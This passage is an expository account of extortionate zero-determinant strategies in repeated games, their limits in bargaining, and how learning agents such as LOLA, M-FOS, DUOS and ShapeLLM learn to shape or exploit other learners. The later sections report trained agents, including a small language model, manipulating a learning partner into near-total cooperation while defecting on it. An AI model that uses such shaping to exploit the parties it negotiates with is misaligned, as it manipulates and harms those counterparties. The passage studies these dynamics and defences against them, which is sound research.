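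This happens with a WSLS partner, which cooperates after mutual defection and is exploited by the extortioner. WSLS then switches to defection and exploits the extortioner whenever the extortioner cooperates, as its ratio sometimes requires. The two never return to mutual cooperation, because WSLS resumes cooperating only after mutual defection, when the extortioner always defects.

With an extortion factor of 2 and the payoffs in the example, Chen and Fu's formula for the long-run shares implies that the extortioner cooperates alone in 8 of every 22 rounds, the WSLS player cooperates alone in 7, and both defect in 7. The extortioner averages −0.45 and the WSLS player −0.23. Both would have been better off with no deal, and a greedier extortioner loses more. Under the usual payoffs, the extortioner averages 2.25 and the WSLS player 1.63.

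So whether an extortioner can be beaten depends on the game as well as the partner. An extortioner is safe only if the two sides' combined payoff when just one of them breaches the deal is at least as high as when there is no deal.

### Misjudged and changing payoffs

If an extortioner is wrong about its partner's payoffs, it enforces its equation between its own payoff and what it thinks the partner receives. The relation between their actual payoffs may be quite different.

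Some errors about the partner's payoffs only change the factor. If every outcome is worth twice as much to the partner as X assumed, a strategy designed to give X twice the partner's surplus gives X only an equal one. Other errors make the factor depend on how the partner plays. Suppose Extort-2 is designed for a partner who gets 5 from exploiting it, but the true figure is 4. Calculated from the long-run shares, X's surplus is then twice that of a partner who always cooperates, 2.6 times that of one who tosses a coin and 3.3 times that of a WSLS player. If the true figure is 6, the ratios are 2, 1.6 and 1.4.

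Hidden penalties can make exact control impossible even for a player who knows the payoffs in general. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, give each player a private inclination to cooperate or defect and a psychological penalty for acting against it. X sees the partner's move but not the inclination, so two rounds that look identical to X can be worth different amounts to the partner, and no single response can offset both. They prove that ZD strategies do not exist in this game. In some cases, when the penalties for the two kinds of inconsistency differ enough, X can still enforce an inequality, such as keeping the partner's payoff below a set level or earning more than the partner.

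Control can also fail because the payoffs change over time. In *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, Nakamura and Ueda (2026) study two alternating games whose average payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. They prove that a strategy that enforces equal payoffs does not always exist in this setting, and that tit-for-tat does not always enforce them.

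Suppose the payoff from exploiting the other side alternates between 4 and 6, and is 6 for one player whenever it is 4 for the other. A partner of TFT can repeatedly defect twice and then cooperate twice, timing the first defection for a round when it pays 6. TFT exploits the partner in return two rounds later, when doing so pays TFT only 4. So although TFT returns every defection, it averages 2 while the partner averages 2.5. Seasonal demand could give the manufacturer or the supplier the same opportunity.

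### Offers of many sizes

Bargainers usually choose among many possible terms rather than just two moves. Nakamura and Ueda restate Ueda's earlier test for whether X can enforce a relation in a repeated game with any finite number of moves. X needs one move that never makes the combination it wants to hold at zero negative, whatever the partner does, and another that never makes it positive. Extort-2 has both, since X's surplus minus twice Y's is 6 or 0 when X defects and −2 or −9 when X cooperates. Giving the partner more options stops X from enforcing this relation only if one of them makes the combination negative when X defects or positive when X cooperates.

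In *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games*, Guo (2014) constructs zero-determinant strategies for games where players have any finite number of moves and each side has different payoffs. The theory can therefore cover negotiations where the parties choose among several offers and the contract is unequal.

Guo also finds a limit on extortion in games such as Snowdrift, where a player who cooperates alone still does better than under mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each side 1, mutual defection gives each side 0, and one-sided cooperation gives the defector 1 + r and the cooperator 1 − r. If r is below 1, the extortion factor cannot exceed (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 3 for r = 0.5. This is the ratio of payoffs in the most unequal single round, so an extortioner cannot enforce a more unequal split over the long run. Many real bargains resemble these games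 more than the prisoner's dilemma, since a bad deal is often still better than none.

The continuous donation game, in which a player can give any amount up to a maximum, is the closest match to bargaining over amounts. Ichinose and Masuda compare their results with those of McAvoy and Hauert, who call strategies that enforce a linear relation in such games autocratic. When a full contribution costs the giver c and brings the other player b, McAvoy and Hauert's condition, adapted to two levels of cooperation, requires δ to be at least (χc + b)/(χb + c). For b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, this is 5/7.

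In an endless game, the same fraction describes a simple strategy in which X always contributes 5/7 of what the partner contributed in the round before. If the partner gives the full amount every time, X earns 3 − 5/7 = 16/7 a round and the partner earns 15/7 − 1 = 8/7. If the partner gives half, both earnings halve. If the partner's contributions vary, X's total minus twice the partner's reduces to a term from the first round and one from the last, so the ratio still holds in the long run.

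This version needs no random choices, so it has no sampling error. If X opens by giving nothing, its total can exceed twice the partner's by at most 5 points, so after 20 rounds the gap averages at most 0.25 points per round. Finer offers therefore make extortion more precise. They also make it more obvious, because the partner gets back the same reduced fraction every time instead of facing an occasional defection.

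In games with more than two players, a player has less control over each opponent's payoff. Nakamura and Ueda list the public goods game, in which several people contribute to a common pot, and Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce, among the games where fair ZD strategies exist. In these games, a player can make its own payoff equal the average payoff of the others, but this does not determine how payoffs are divided among them.

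Even the continuous game does not fully model haggling, because both sides choose their contributions at the same time and neither can see and reject an offer before it takes effect. A player who finds the terms unacceptable can respond only by giving less in later rounds.

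## What the extorted player can do, and why it resembles an ultimatum

The extortioner's partner determines where on the enforced line the two players' payoffs fall. It can cooperate fully and accept the smaller share, defect and leave both with P, or do something in between. Which option makes sense depends largely on whether the extortioner will ever change its strategy.

### The best reply to an extortioner who never changes

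Suppose X plays Extort-2 regardless of what Y does. The two players' average payoffs must then lie on the line from (1, 1) to (3.5, 2.25). Both payoffs rise along this line, so Y does best at the far end, which lies on the edge of the feasible region between (3, 3) and (5, 0). Every point on that edge is a mixture of CC and DC, the two outcomes in which Y cooperates, so Y reaches it by always cooperating. Always cooperating is also Y's best response to any other extortion factor above 1, because every extortionate line leaves the feasible region through this edge. Press and Dyson conclude that Y no longer faces a dilemma, since it can raise its own score only by raising X's even more.

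A single defection shows why Y doesn't gain by cheating. If Y otherwise always cooperates, Y gets 3 points in a round when X cooperates and 0 when X defects. X's cooperation also raises the probability that X cooperates in the next round from 1/3 to 8/9, a difference of 5/9. Counting these later effects, each time X cooperates is worth 3 × (1 + 5/9 + (5/9)² + …) = 6.75 points to Y.

If Y defects once while X cooperates, Y gains 2 points in that round, but X's probability of cooperating next falls from 8/9 to 1/2, which lowers Y's expected later payoff by 7/18 × 6.75, or about 2.6 points. If Y defects once while X also defects, Y gains 1 point, but X's probability of cooperating next falls from 1/3 to 0, which lowers Y's expected later payoff by 2.25 points. Y can't know beforehand what X will do, but defecting lowers Y's total expected payoff in either case.

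Roemheld (2013), in the economics thesis *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, points out that an impatient Y may still prefer to defect. If the game continues with probability δ and Extort-2 opens with cooperation, steady cooperation is Y's best reply only when δ is at least 0.88 (about eight expected rounds). Against TFT, the threshold is 2/3 (three expected rounds).

### What refusal costs each side

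When Y defects once, X loses exactly twice as much as Y. If X cooperated in that round, Y's net loss is about 0.6 points and X's is 1.25. If X defected, the losses are 1.25 and 2.5. In general, X loses χ points for every point of surplus that Y gives up.

If Y refuses by always defecting, both players average 1 point a round. Against Extort-2, Y then loses 1.25 points a round compared with always cooperating, and X loses 2.5. Against an extortioner with a factor of 10, Y loses only 0.31 and X loses 3.13. So a refusal hurts a greedier extortioner more and its partner less.

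### Five replies to Extort-2

| Partner's strategy | Long-run shares of CC, CD, DC, DD | Extort-2 averages | Partner averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/4, 0, 1/4, 0 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| WSLS | 0, 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| TFT | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another Extort-2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The WSLS row follows from what happens after each outcome, with X's move first:

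- After CC, Y cooperates again. The next round is CC with probability 8/9 and DC with probability 1/9.
- After CD, Y has just earned 5 and defects again. X cooperates half the time, so the next round is CD or DD with equal probability.
- After DC, Y has just earned 0 and switches to defection. The next round is CD with probability 1/3 and DD with probability 2/3.
- After DD, Y has just earned 1 and switches to cooperation, but X never cooperates after mutual defection. The next round is always DC.

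Only CC leads to CC, so once the players leave mutual cooperation they never return to it, and v₁ is zero. DC now follows only from DD, which always leads to it, so v₃ = v₄. CD follows from half of the CD rounds and a third of the DC rounds, so v₂ = v₂/2 + v₃/3, which makes v₂ two thirds of v₃. Because the shares add up to 1, they are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The averages are

X: 1/4 × 0 + 3/8 × 5 + 3/8 × 1 = 2.25  
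Y: 1/4 × 5 + 3/8 × 0 + 3/8 × 1 = 1.625

The surpluses are 1.25 and 0.625, in the usual ratio of two to one. WSLS gets half the surplus it would get by always cooperating.

TFT gets no surplus, although it would cooperate forever with a fair partner. If both players open with cooperation, X first defects after nine rounds on average, and TFT copies the defection in the next round. With probability 2/3, X defects again in that same round, and the result is DD. Both players then defect forever, because X's last probability is zero and TFT copies X. With probability 1/3, X cooperates while TFT retaliates, and TFT then returns to cooperation, but this only delays mutual defection. The first round of mutual defection comes after about 13 rounds on average, and X finishes 5 points ahead in total because one of its defections goes unanswered.

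The enforced lines give the same result. TFT holds the two average payoffs equal and Extort-2 holds X's surplus at twice Y's, so both surpluses must be zero.

In his 2012 critique, Shulman says TFT behaves here exactly as a player would when refusing an unfair ultimatum. He adds that TFT quickly forgives an extortioner that switches to a fairer strategy. The extortioner would have to cooperate once while TFT was still defecting, losing a single point.

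### The ultimatum reading

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept any positive amount.

Press and Dyson argue that extortion leads to an ultimatum game when Y has a theory of mind about X, meaning that Y thinks X has a strategy and can change it in response to Y. A Y without a theory of mind simply adjusts its play to raise its own score, and may therefore learn to give in. To a Y with one, X's choice of χ works as a proposal. Y accepts by cooperating, or rejects by defecting in the hope that X will reduce χ, perhaps to the fair value of 1. Press and Dyson advise X to watch such a partner for signs of refusal. If X has "gone to lunch", leaving a fixed strategy in place, they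 regard Y's resistance as futile.

With a factor of 2, X offers Y a third of the combined surplus, and with a factor of 3, a quarter. Unlike the sum of money in the ultimatum game, the combined surplus shrinks as the demand grows, because X takes its larger share by defecting. The surplus is 4 points a round under mutual cooperation, 3.75 when Y fully accepts a factor of 2, and close to 3.33 for very large factors.

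The comparison is loose in other ways too. X never announces the offer, so Y must infer it from X's moves. Y can partly refuse by cooperating less often, and can change its mind in any round. The rules of the ultimatum game determine who proposes, whereas either player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can try to extort the other.

In games where T + S is below 2P, Y can also hurt the extortioner more than a rejected ultimatum would. Roemheld gives an example with T = 11, R = 10, P = 9 and S = 0, in which X uses an extortion factor of 10. If Y chooses each move by coin toss, Y ends up about a quarter of a point worse off than with no deal, and X about two and a half points worse off.

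### Is the extortioner committed?

Full cooperation is Y's best reply only if X will stick to its strategy, but X has a reason not to. Against a partner who always cooperates, Extort-2 earns 3.5, while always defecting would earn 5. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so, as Roemheld observes, extortion paired with unconditional cooperation is not one. If Y expects X to switch to always defecting, Y has good reason not to cooperate fully.

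Under the folk theorem, the same payoffs, 3.5 and 2.25, can still be an equilibrium outcome between patient players. Y could cooperate as long as X defects in no more than a quarter of the rounds, and defect forever if X defects more often. Y's threat would then enforce an arrangement that exploits Y. Y has to keep a record of X's moves to do this, because it can't tell from a single defection whether X has exceeded the agreed share.

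D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, prove a related result for a version of the trust game, in which only one player can extort. That player can do so by cooperating at a fixed rate below 100 per cent. The extortioner can earn more than the mutual cooperation payoff in equilibrium if the partner can observe this rate, but not if the partner reacts only to the previous outcome.

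Their experiment agreed with the theory. Participants met a new partner in every round, and some partners could see how often the potential extortioner had cooperated so far. When partners could see this, 10 of 29 potential extortioners earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff by choosing their moves round by round, as did 17 of 29 who chose a fixed rate in advance. When partners saw only the previous move, none of the 27 potential extortioners did. Giving partners more information about X's behaviour therefore made extortion easier to sustain, at least in a game whose rules determined in advance which side could extort.

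In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the player who commits first has the advantage. If Y visibly commits to TFT before X has chosen a strategy, X's best reply is steady cooperation, and both earn 3. If Y commits to Extort-2 instead, X's best reply is still to cooperate, but X earns only 2.25. Press and Dyson's theorem gives a player a rule to commit to, but it doesn't show why one player would be able to commit before the other. In the contract example, a manufacturer might commit first by leaving payments to a department that has no authority to change its procedures, so the supplier would gain nothing by protesting to that department.

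If neither side is committed, Y can gain more from refusing than it loses. Suppose the players end up with either full acceptance of a factor of 2 or a fair deal, and ignore the few rounds they need to settle into either. Y loses 1.25 points in each round of complete refusal compared with accepting. A fair deal then gives Y 0.75 more per round than acceptance would, so Y makes up the loss if the fair deal lasts at least 1.7 times as long as the refusal did. X loses 2 points in each round of holding out compared with conceding a fair deal, and would gain only 0.5 more per round after winning, so X's win would have to last four times as long as the standoff to make up the loss. On these numbers, Y can justify a longer standoff than X. Chen and Fu study fixed strategies that put similar pressure on an extortioner who tries to maximize its own payoff.

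Shulman suggests that a player who refuses for a while and then offers to cooperate again can be described without mentioning minds, as using one strategy with a long memory. This fits with Press and Dyson's proof that a longer memory gives Y no scoring advantage. Their proof assumes that X's strategy is fixed, and refusal helps Y only if it makes X change strategy.

### What the partner knows and wants

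Y also has to know what X is doing. Extort-2 defects after one in nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Y could easily take these defections for mistakes, in which case it may cooperate without realizing that it has accepted an offer. If Y expects a committed X to respond to pressure, it may refuse for a long time and gain nothing. X has a similar problem. If Y keeps defecting, X may not know whether Y has rejected the offer or hasn't yet learned that cooperating raises its payoff.

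Finally, the argument for accepting assumes that Y cares only about its own payoff. Each point of surplus that Y gives up reduces X's lead by χ − 1 points, which is one point when χ is 2 and nine points when χ is 10. If Y is willing to give up a point only if that cuts X's lead by at least five, it should accept a factor of 2 and reject a factor of 10. Such preferences are common enough to matter, since people in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even though this reduced their own earnings.

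Such a preference can also act as a commitment. If X knows that Y would rather get nothing than a third of the surplus, X has no reason to offer a third.

### The early debate over what the theorem shows

The online magazine Edge published a discussion of the result in June 2012 under the title *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012). William Poundstone, who had written a popular book on the prisoner's dilemma, claimed there that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". He saw the result as a challenge to the lesson people had drawn from Axelrod's tournaments, that the most successful strategies are fair.

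Shulman found the theorem astounding but thought claims like this confused outscoring an opponent with scoring well overall. Tit-for-tat (TFT) does well because both sides score highly in many of its matches. An extortioner wins matches, but often low-scoring ones. Its prospects are best against a single partner who adapts.

The strategies in the table above illustrate his point. Suppose each of the five plays a long, error-free match against all five, including a copy of itself. Extort-2 is never outscored in the long run, yet it averages only 1.75 points a round. The other four average between 2.2 and 2.25, and always cooperate, the easiest of the five to exploit, has the highest average. Never being outscored therefore doesn't guarantee a high total, though another set of opponents could produce a different ranking.

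Dyson drew a bleaker conclusion in the Press and Dyson discussion on Edge. After seeing that Extort-2 won many matches in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament but scored poorly, he wrote that the strategies with the best scores were the worst for evolution. This measures evolutionary success by the number of matches won. In the same discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to calling an individual who adjusts its play "evolutionary", because evolution happens in populations. A successful strategy spreads and increasingly meets copies of itself, and two extortioners who meet get nothing from each other. Adami and Hintze (2013) developed this objection in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. They too noted that an extorted player could refuse, as in an ultimatum game.

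Press did not want people to read the theorem as a defence of greed. He proposed adding a penalty to the agreement in which each player uses an equalizer to set the other's payoff to 3. If one player's score drops, the other must have broken the agreement, and the injured player may lower the other's score by the same amount for the same length of time. This penalty gives both players a reason to keep the agreement, which the equalizers alone do not. But the penalty cannot always be large enough. A partner who always defects lowers the other player's score by 2.5 points a round, while an equalizer can lower the defector's score by at most 2, so the penalty would have to last at least a quarter longer than the breach.

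## Extortion against opponents that learn

Always cooperating is the best reply to an extortioner who never changes, but a partner usually has to discover this by trial and error. After each match, many learning agents estimate which small change in their strategy would have raised their own payoff, then make that change. Machine-learning researchers call such an agent a naive learner because it treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings.

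### How extortion leads a naive learner to cooperate

Suppose Y cooperates with the same probability q in every round, and X plays Extort-2. In the long run, X cooperates in a fraction 6q/(9 − q) of rounds, which gives Y a surplus of 5q(3 − q)/(9 − q). The slope in the table is the rate at which Y's average payoff rises with q.

| q | Y's average | X's average | Slope for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
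| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 2.47 | 1.26 |
| 0.75 | 2.02 | 3.05 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 0.78 |

The slope is positive everywhere, so Y always gains by cooperating a little more. If Y raises q by a tenth of the slope after each match, it goes from never cooperating to always cooperating in eight updates.

Y's first gain comes from exploiting X. When a Y that otherwise always defects cooperates once, it loses 1 point. X then cooperates with probability 1/3 and, while Y keeps defecting, continues to cooperate with probability 1/2 each round. On average, Y exploits X for two thirds of a round, which earns Y 8/3 points. Y's net gain is 5/3, the slope in the first row, and X's is 10/3.

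Against an opponent who ignores Y's moves, the same learner's q falls to zero instead, because each time it cooperates it loses 1 or 2 points and gets nothing back.

### Where adapting paths end

A learner that remembers the last round has five probabilities to adjust, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. It might get stuck on a local peak, where every small change lowers its payoff although a better strategy exists elsewhere. Press and Dyson predicted that this would not happen against an extortioner. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) reports that Chen and Zinger later proved the prediction for some repeated prisoner's dilemmas without discounting, and extends the proof to games in which later rounds count for less.

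An adapting path is a sequence of strategies in which each earns Y more than the one before, and it stops only when Y can't improve further. The theorem applies when X plays a ZD strategy that makes both players' payoffs rise together, including extortionate strategies, generous strategies and TFT. Every adapting path then ends with Y cooperating in every round. The theorem doesn't determine what Y would do after defecting, because by then Y never defects.

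Three conditions apply:

- X must keep the same strategy throughout.
- The discount factor δ must be above the minimum at which such ZD strategies exist, which is 1/2 for the usual payoffs.
- T + S must lie between 2P and 2R, as it does with the usual payoffs.

The definition doesn't limit the size of a step, so a path can end only at a best reply. For a learner that moves in small steps, the useful result is in the proof, where Miyagawa and colleagues calculate how Y's payoff responds to each of the five probabilities. Raising any of the four that depend on the previous round never lowers Y's payoff, whatever strategy Y starts with. Raising the probability of cooperating in the first round sometimes does, but not once the other four are at their maximum.

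The third condition matters because an extortioner and its opponent can both end up below P when T + S is less than 2P. Suppose Y starts by always defecting and then tries cooperating once in a while. Only Y cooperates in those rounds, which makes both players' surpluses negative. Y's first attempt to cooperate therefore lowers its own payoff, and it goes back to defecting.

The theorem also assumes exact expected payoffs. A learner that estimates its payoffs from 20-round matches will often adjust its strategy in the wrong direction, because chance alone can shift the result of such a match by more than a point.

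### When the extortioner adjusts too

In Hilbe and colleagues' work on adaptive dynamics, every player enforces a line and then changes it. They describe each strategy by its baseline payoff and the slope of its line, which is 1/χ, and assume that the current strategy moves toward whichever slight variant earns the most against it. The slope never changes, and if it is positive, the baseline payoff rises until it reaches R.

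The players' average payoffs lie where their two lines cross. If both players have the same baseline K, both average K whatever their slopes, so changing only the slope gains nothing, but raising the baseline does. For example, two Extort-2 players earn 1 each. If one concedes by raising its baseline to 1.3 while keeping its slope, its average rises to 1.1 and the other's rises to 1.2.

Repeated concessions of this kind turn an extortioner with a factor of 2 into a generous player with the same factor. The calculation assumes a very large population, in which falling behind one opponent does a player no harm. The result suggests that extortion is most stable when only one side learns.

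### Learning to shape a learner: LOLA and M-FOS

In the examples so far, someone chose the extortioner's strategy in advance. Starting in 2017, machine-learning researchers built agents that learn how to influence another learner, an approach they call opponent shaping.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the first well-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ_X and θ_Y stand for the adjustable numbers in the two players' strategies, and V for X's expected payoff. A naive learner changes θ_X to raise V(θ_X, θ_Y). As *Best Response Shaping* (2024) explains, LOLA instead raises V(θ_X, θ_Y + Δθ_Y), where Δθ_Y is the step a naive Y is about to take. That step depends on X's strategy, so LOLA can favour changes that slightly lower X's payoff now but push Y toward cooperation. When two LOLA agents trained together, they learned tit-for-tat.

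LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and requires knowledge of how the opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions. Its agent, M-FOS, plays a larger game in which each move is a strategy for one whole repeated game. Given the strategies both players used in the last game, M-FOS picks its next strategy and receives the resulting payoff while the opponent updates. It learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over 100 such updates.

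Lu and colleagues used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. The table gives surpluses, so mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1.

| First player | Second player | First player's surplus | Second player's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
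| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LOLA scored higher than the naive learner, but both did far better than two naive learners playing each other, who ended up defecting. M-FOS left the naive learner worse off than mutual defection, which no extortionate ZD strategy could do in this game. M-FOS played TFT until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection.

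The result against LOLA is less reliable. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better score. One method produced the exploitation in the table, while the other produced almost full mutual cooperation.

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and reply to it almost optimally. M-FOS's surplus fell to 1.29, and the payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as under ZD extortion. They believe this was the first time a learning algorithm had discovered extortion of this kind. Because this opponent no longer lagged behind, M-FOS needed a strategy that worked even against a best reply.

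### Why a changing strategy can take more

A learner that has found its best reply to a fixed strategy never earns less than P, because always defecting would earn at least that. A naive learner facing a changing strategy has no such guarantee, because it adjusts to what X did last, and X may have changed its strategy since then.

Suppose the earlier learner, which cooperates with probability q, changes q by a thousandth of the slope after each long match. X has two strategies. The first always defects. Y then loses 1 point each time it cooperates, so the slope is −1 and q falls by 0.001 per match. The second is (1, 0, 0.1, 0), which cooperates until Y defects and, once Y cooperates again, takes an average of ten rounds to do the same. When q is 1, Y gains 2 points from a single defection and then loses 30, so the slope is 28.

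X can therefore defect in 19 matches in a row while q falls only from 1 to 0.981. One match with the second strategy, where the slope is then about 20, brings q back to 1. Over the cycle, X averages 4.88 and Y averages 0.14. No extortion factor would give X more than 4.33 or Y less than 1. The second strategy isn't a ZD strategy. X gains because Y learns slowly from the matches that hurt it and quickly from the one that rewards cooperation.

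Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested whether the changes themselves matter. Their agent, DUOS, uses a learning rule found by computer search, and when deployed its only inputs are its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. By the end of 50 matches of 20 rounds against a naive learner, with the usual payoffs, DUOS was cooperating in 16.4 per cent of rounds and the learner in 92.9 per cent.

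Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. So the final strategy could exploit a partner that already cooperated, but it could not make the learner cooperative.

### ShapeLLM: shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, carried the idea over to language models. Both of their players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, which they trained further on the game. This differs from asking an untrained model to play. Their payoffs are also slightly different from the usual ones:

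| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

One model was a naive learner. Its prompt described the game and gave the last round's moves, and it updated after every episode of 20 rounds to raise its own payoff. The other model, the shaper, was trained with a method called ShapeLLM. Its prompt also contained a running count of how often each of the four outcomes had occurred, which carried over between episodes. The shaper updated only after a trial of five episodes, to raise its total payoff for the whole trial. Its training could therefore reward a move that raised its payoff only after the learner had changed.

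After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The shaper earned an average of 3.96 a round across five random seeds, and the naive learner earned 0.10. Two naive learners trained together earned 1.00 each. These averages imply that the shaper defected on a cooperating partner in about 97 per cent of rounds.

Garcia Segura and colleagues state that 3.96 is more than any ZD extortion or tit-for-tat strategy could obtain, and the arithmetic supports them. With a T of 4, an extortioner that leaves a fully cooperative partner with almost no surplus must defect in nearly two thirds of the rounds, which earns it just under 3.67. Tit-for-tat earns at most 3. The shaper exceeded the extortioner's limit because its partner kept cooperating even though the partner would have earned more by always defecting.

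During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, and finally reduced it slowly to almost none. The learner may have kept cooperating because it learned from its own moves. Once it was cooperating almost every time, it seldom tried defecting and so had few chances to learn that defecting would bring a higher payoff.

Several checks make it unlikely that the result was a fluke of the set-up:

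- The learner's initial habits made little difference. Whether it started by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, the shaper averaged between 3.95 and 3.99.
- Extra information was not enough. When one of two naive learners also saw a count of outcomes in the current episode, both still earned 1.00.
- Changes to the wording and layout of the prompt did not stop the shaping.

What the shaper taught the learner depended on the shaper's own payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6, the shaper taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return, and the learner earned 2.86 instead of 1. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses shaping for a similar purpose in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. Agents trained with a shaping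 method produced more total wealth than agents that simply pursued their own rewards.

The ShapeLLM study was much simpler than a negotiation between deployed AI agents. It used one small model, and each move was a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. The players couldn't ask for better terms, complain about a defection or reason in writing before they chose. Garcia Segura and colleagues expect that language could change the results considerably.

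The shaper also had advantages that a real extortioner might lack. It trained against the same learner it later faced, and its designers tuned its learning rate and other settings separately for different games and opponents, while the learner mostly kept standard settings. Most importantly, the method works on a partner that keeps training on the outcomes of its deals. The results provide little evidence about a model whose weights stay fixed while it negotiates, although such a model may adapt to what it reads during the conversation.

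### Learning that also weighs fairness

Naive learners are easy to extort because they respond only to their own payoff. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compare this selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL). Both kinds of learner try out small random changes to a memory-one strategy. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. An FMTL learner applies one of two other tests:

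- With probability ω, it keeps the change only if the two players' total payoff rises.
- With probability 1 − ω, it keeps the change only if the gap between their payoffs shrinks.

The probability ω falls as the gap between the players' payoffs grows, so the learner mainly tries to raise their combined payoff when the gap is small and to reduce inequality when one player pulls ahead.

McAvoy and colleagues first simulated the donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, from 100,000 random pairs of starting strategies. When both players were selfish, about 6 per cent of the pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When one player used FMTL, most pairs cooperated.

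The difference was greatest when both players started by always defecting. Two selfish learners never escaped mutual defection, but an FMTL learner with a selfish partner did. Because their payoffs were equal, the FMTL learner looked for ways to raise the total and began to cooperate occasionally, which lowered its own payoff at first. The fairness test then led it towards cooperating only when its partner did, until cooperating became the selfish partner's best reply.

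Learners need both the fairness test and the total-payoff test. Those that used only the fairness test ended with equal but low payoffs, and those that used only the total-payoff test cooperated unconditionally while their selfish partner defected. Learners that combined fairness with their own payoff did about as badly as selfish learners.

FMTL needs time to outperform selfish learning. McAvoy and colleagues had learning rules compete based on their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, a selfish learner did better whatever rule its partner used. After about 60 steps, FMTL did better and could spread from a small minority. This held for every prisoner's dilemma they studied, but in some other games selfish learning survived no matter how long the players had to learn.

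Against a fixed extortioner, any change that raises Y's surplus also raises X's lead, so it passes the first test and fails the second. Any change that lowers Y's surplus does the reverse. A greedier extortioner gets further ahead of a cooperating partner, so it meets more resistance. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, the selfish learner learned to cooperate fully with a fixed extortioner, while the FMTL learner did not.

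This partial refusal costs Y money if X never changes. It also requires Y to know what each outcome is worth to X, which a negotiator often has to guess. The selfish learners that FMTL won over were not trying to shape it, and an opponent that does, such as M-FOS, might find a way to exploit a rule that reacts predictably to a gap in payoffs.

### What a regret guarantee protects

Some learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to have average regret that shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single choice would have earned against the same opposing play. How much this guarantee helps against extortion depends on what counts as a choice.

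If the choice is a move in one round, the no-regret guarantee prevents both exploitation and cooperation. With X's moves held fixed, defecting always earns Y 1 or 2 points more than cooperating. Each time Y cooperates, it therefore adds at least 1 point of regret, so its average regret can approach zero only if it almost stops cooperating. Y ends up defecting even against TFT and earns about 1 point per round instead of the 3 it could have earned. This happens because regret is calculated with X's moves held fixed, although TFT would have cooperated if Y had.

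The guarantee is more useful if Y chooses a strategy for a whole match. Y then compares its record with what each strategy would have earned against the sequence of strategies X used. One available strategy is to always defect, which earns at least P in every match, so Y's long-run average cannot stay below P. This would stop the cycle in which X averaged 4.88 and Y 0.14, because Y would have averaged 1 by always defecting. It would also have protected ShapeLLM's naive learner, whose regret in the final games was at least 0.9 points a round. Against TFT, the best strategy is steady cooperation, so such a learner can still cooperate with an honest partner.

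Against a fixed Extort-2, however, always cooperating is the best strategy in hindsight. A learner with vanishing regret must therefore earn close to 2.25, and it can do so only by accepting the extortioner's terms. The no-regret guarantee takes X's strategies as given, so it does not account for the possibility that refusing might have made X offer better terms later. It ensures that Y gets at least the no-deal payoff, but not any particular share of the gains from a deal.

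### Training against exploiters

Another defence is to train a learner against opponents built to exploit it. Lee and colleagues added this to DUOS's training. They froze DUOS's learning rule and trained an exploiter that could see DUOS's current strategy before choosing its own. They then added the exploiter to DUOS's training partners, resumed training, and repeated the process for six rounds.

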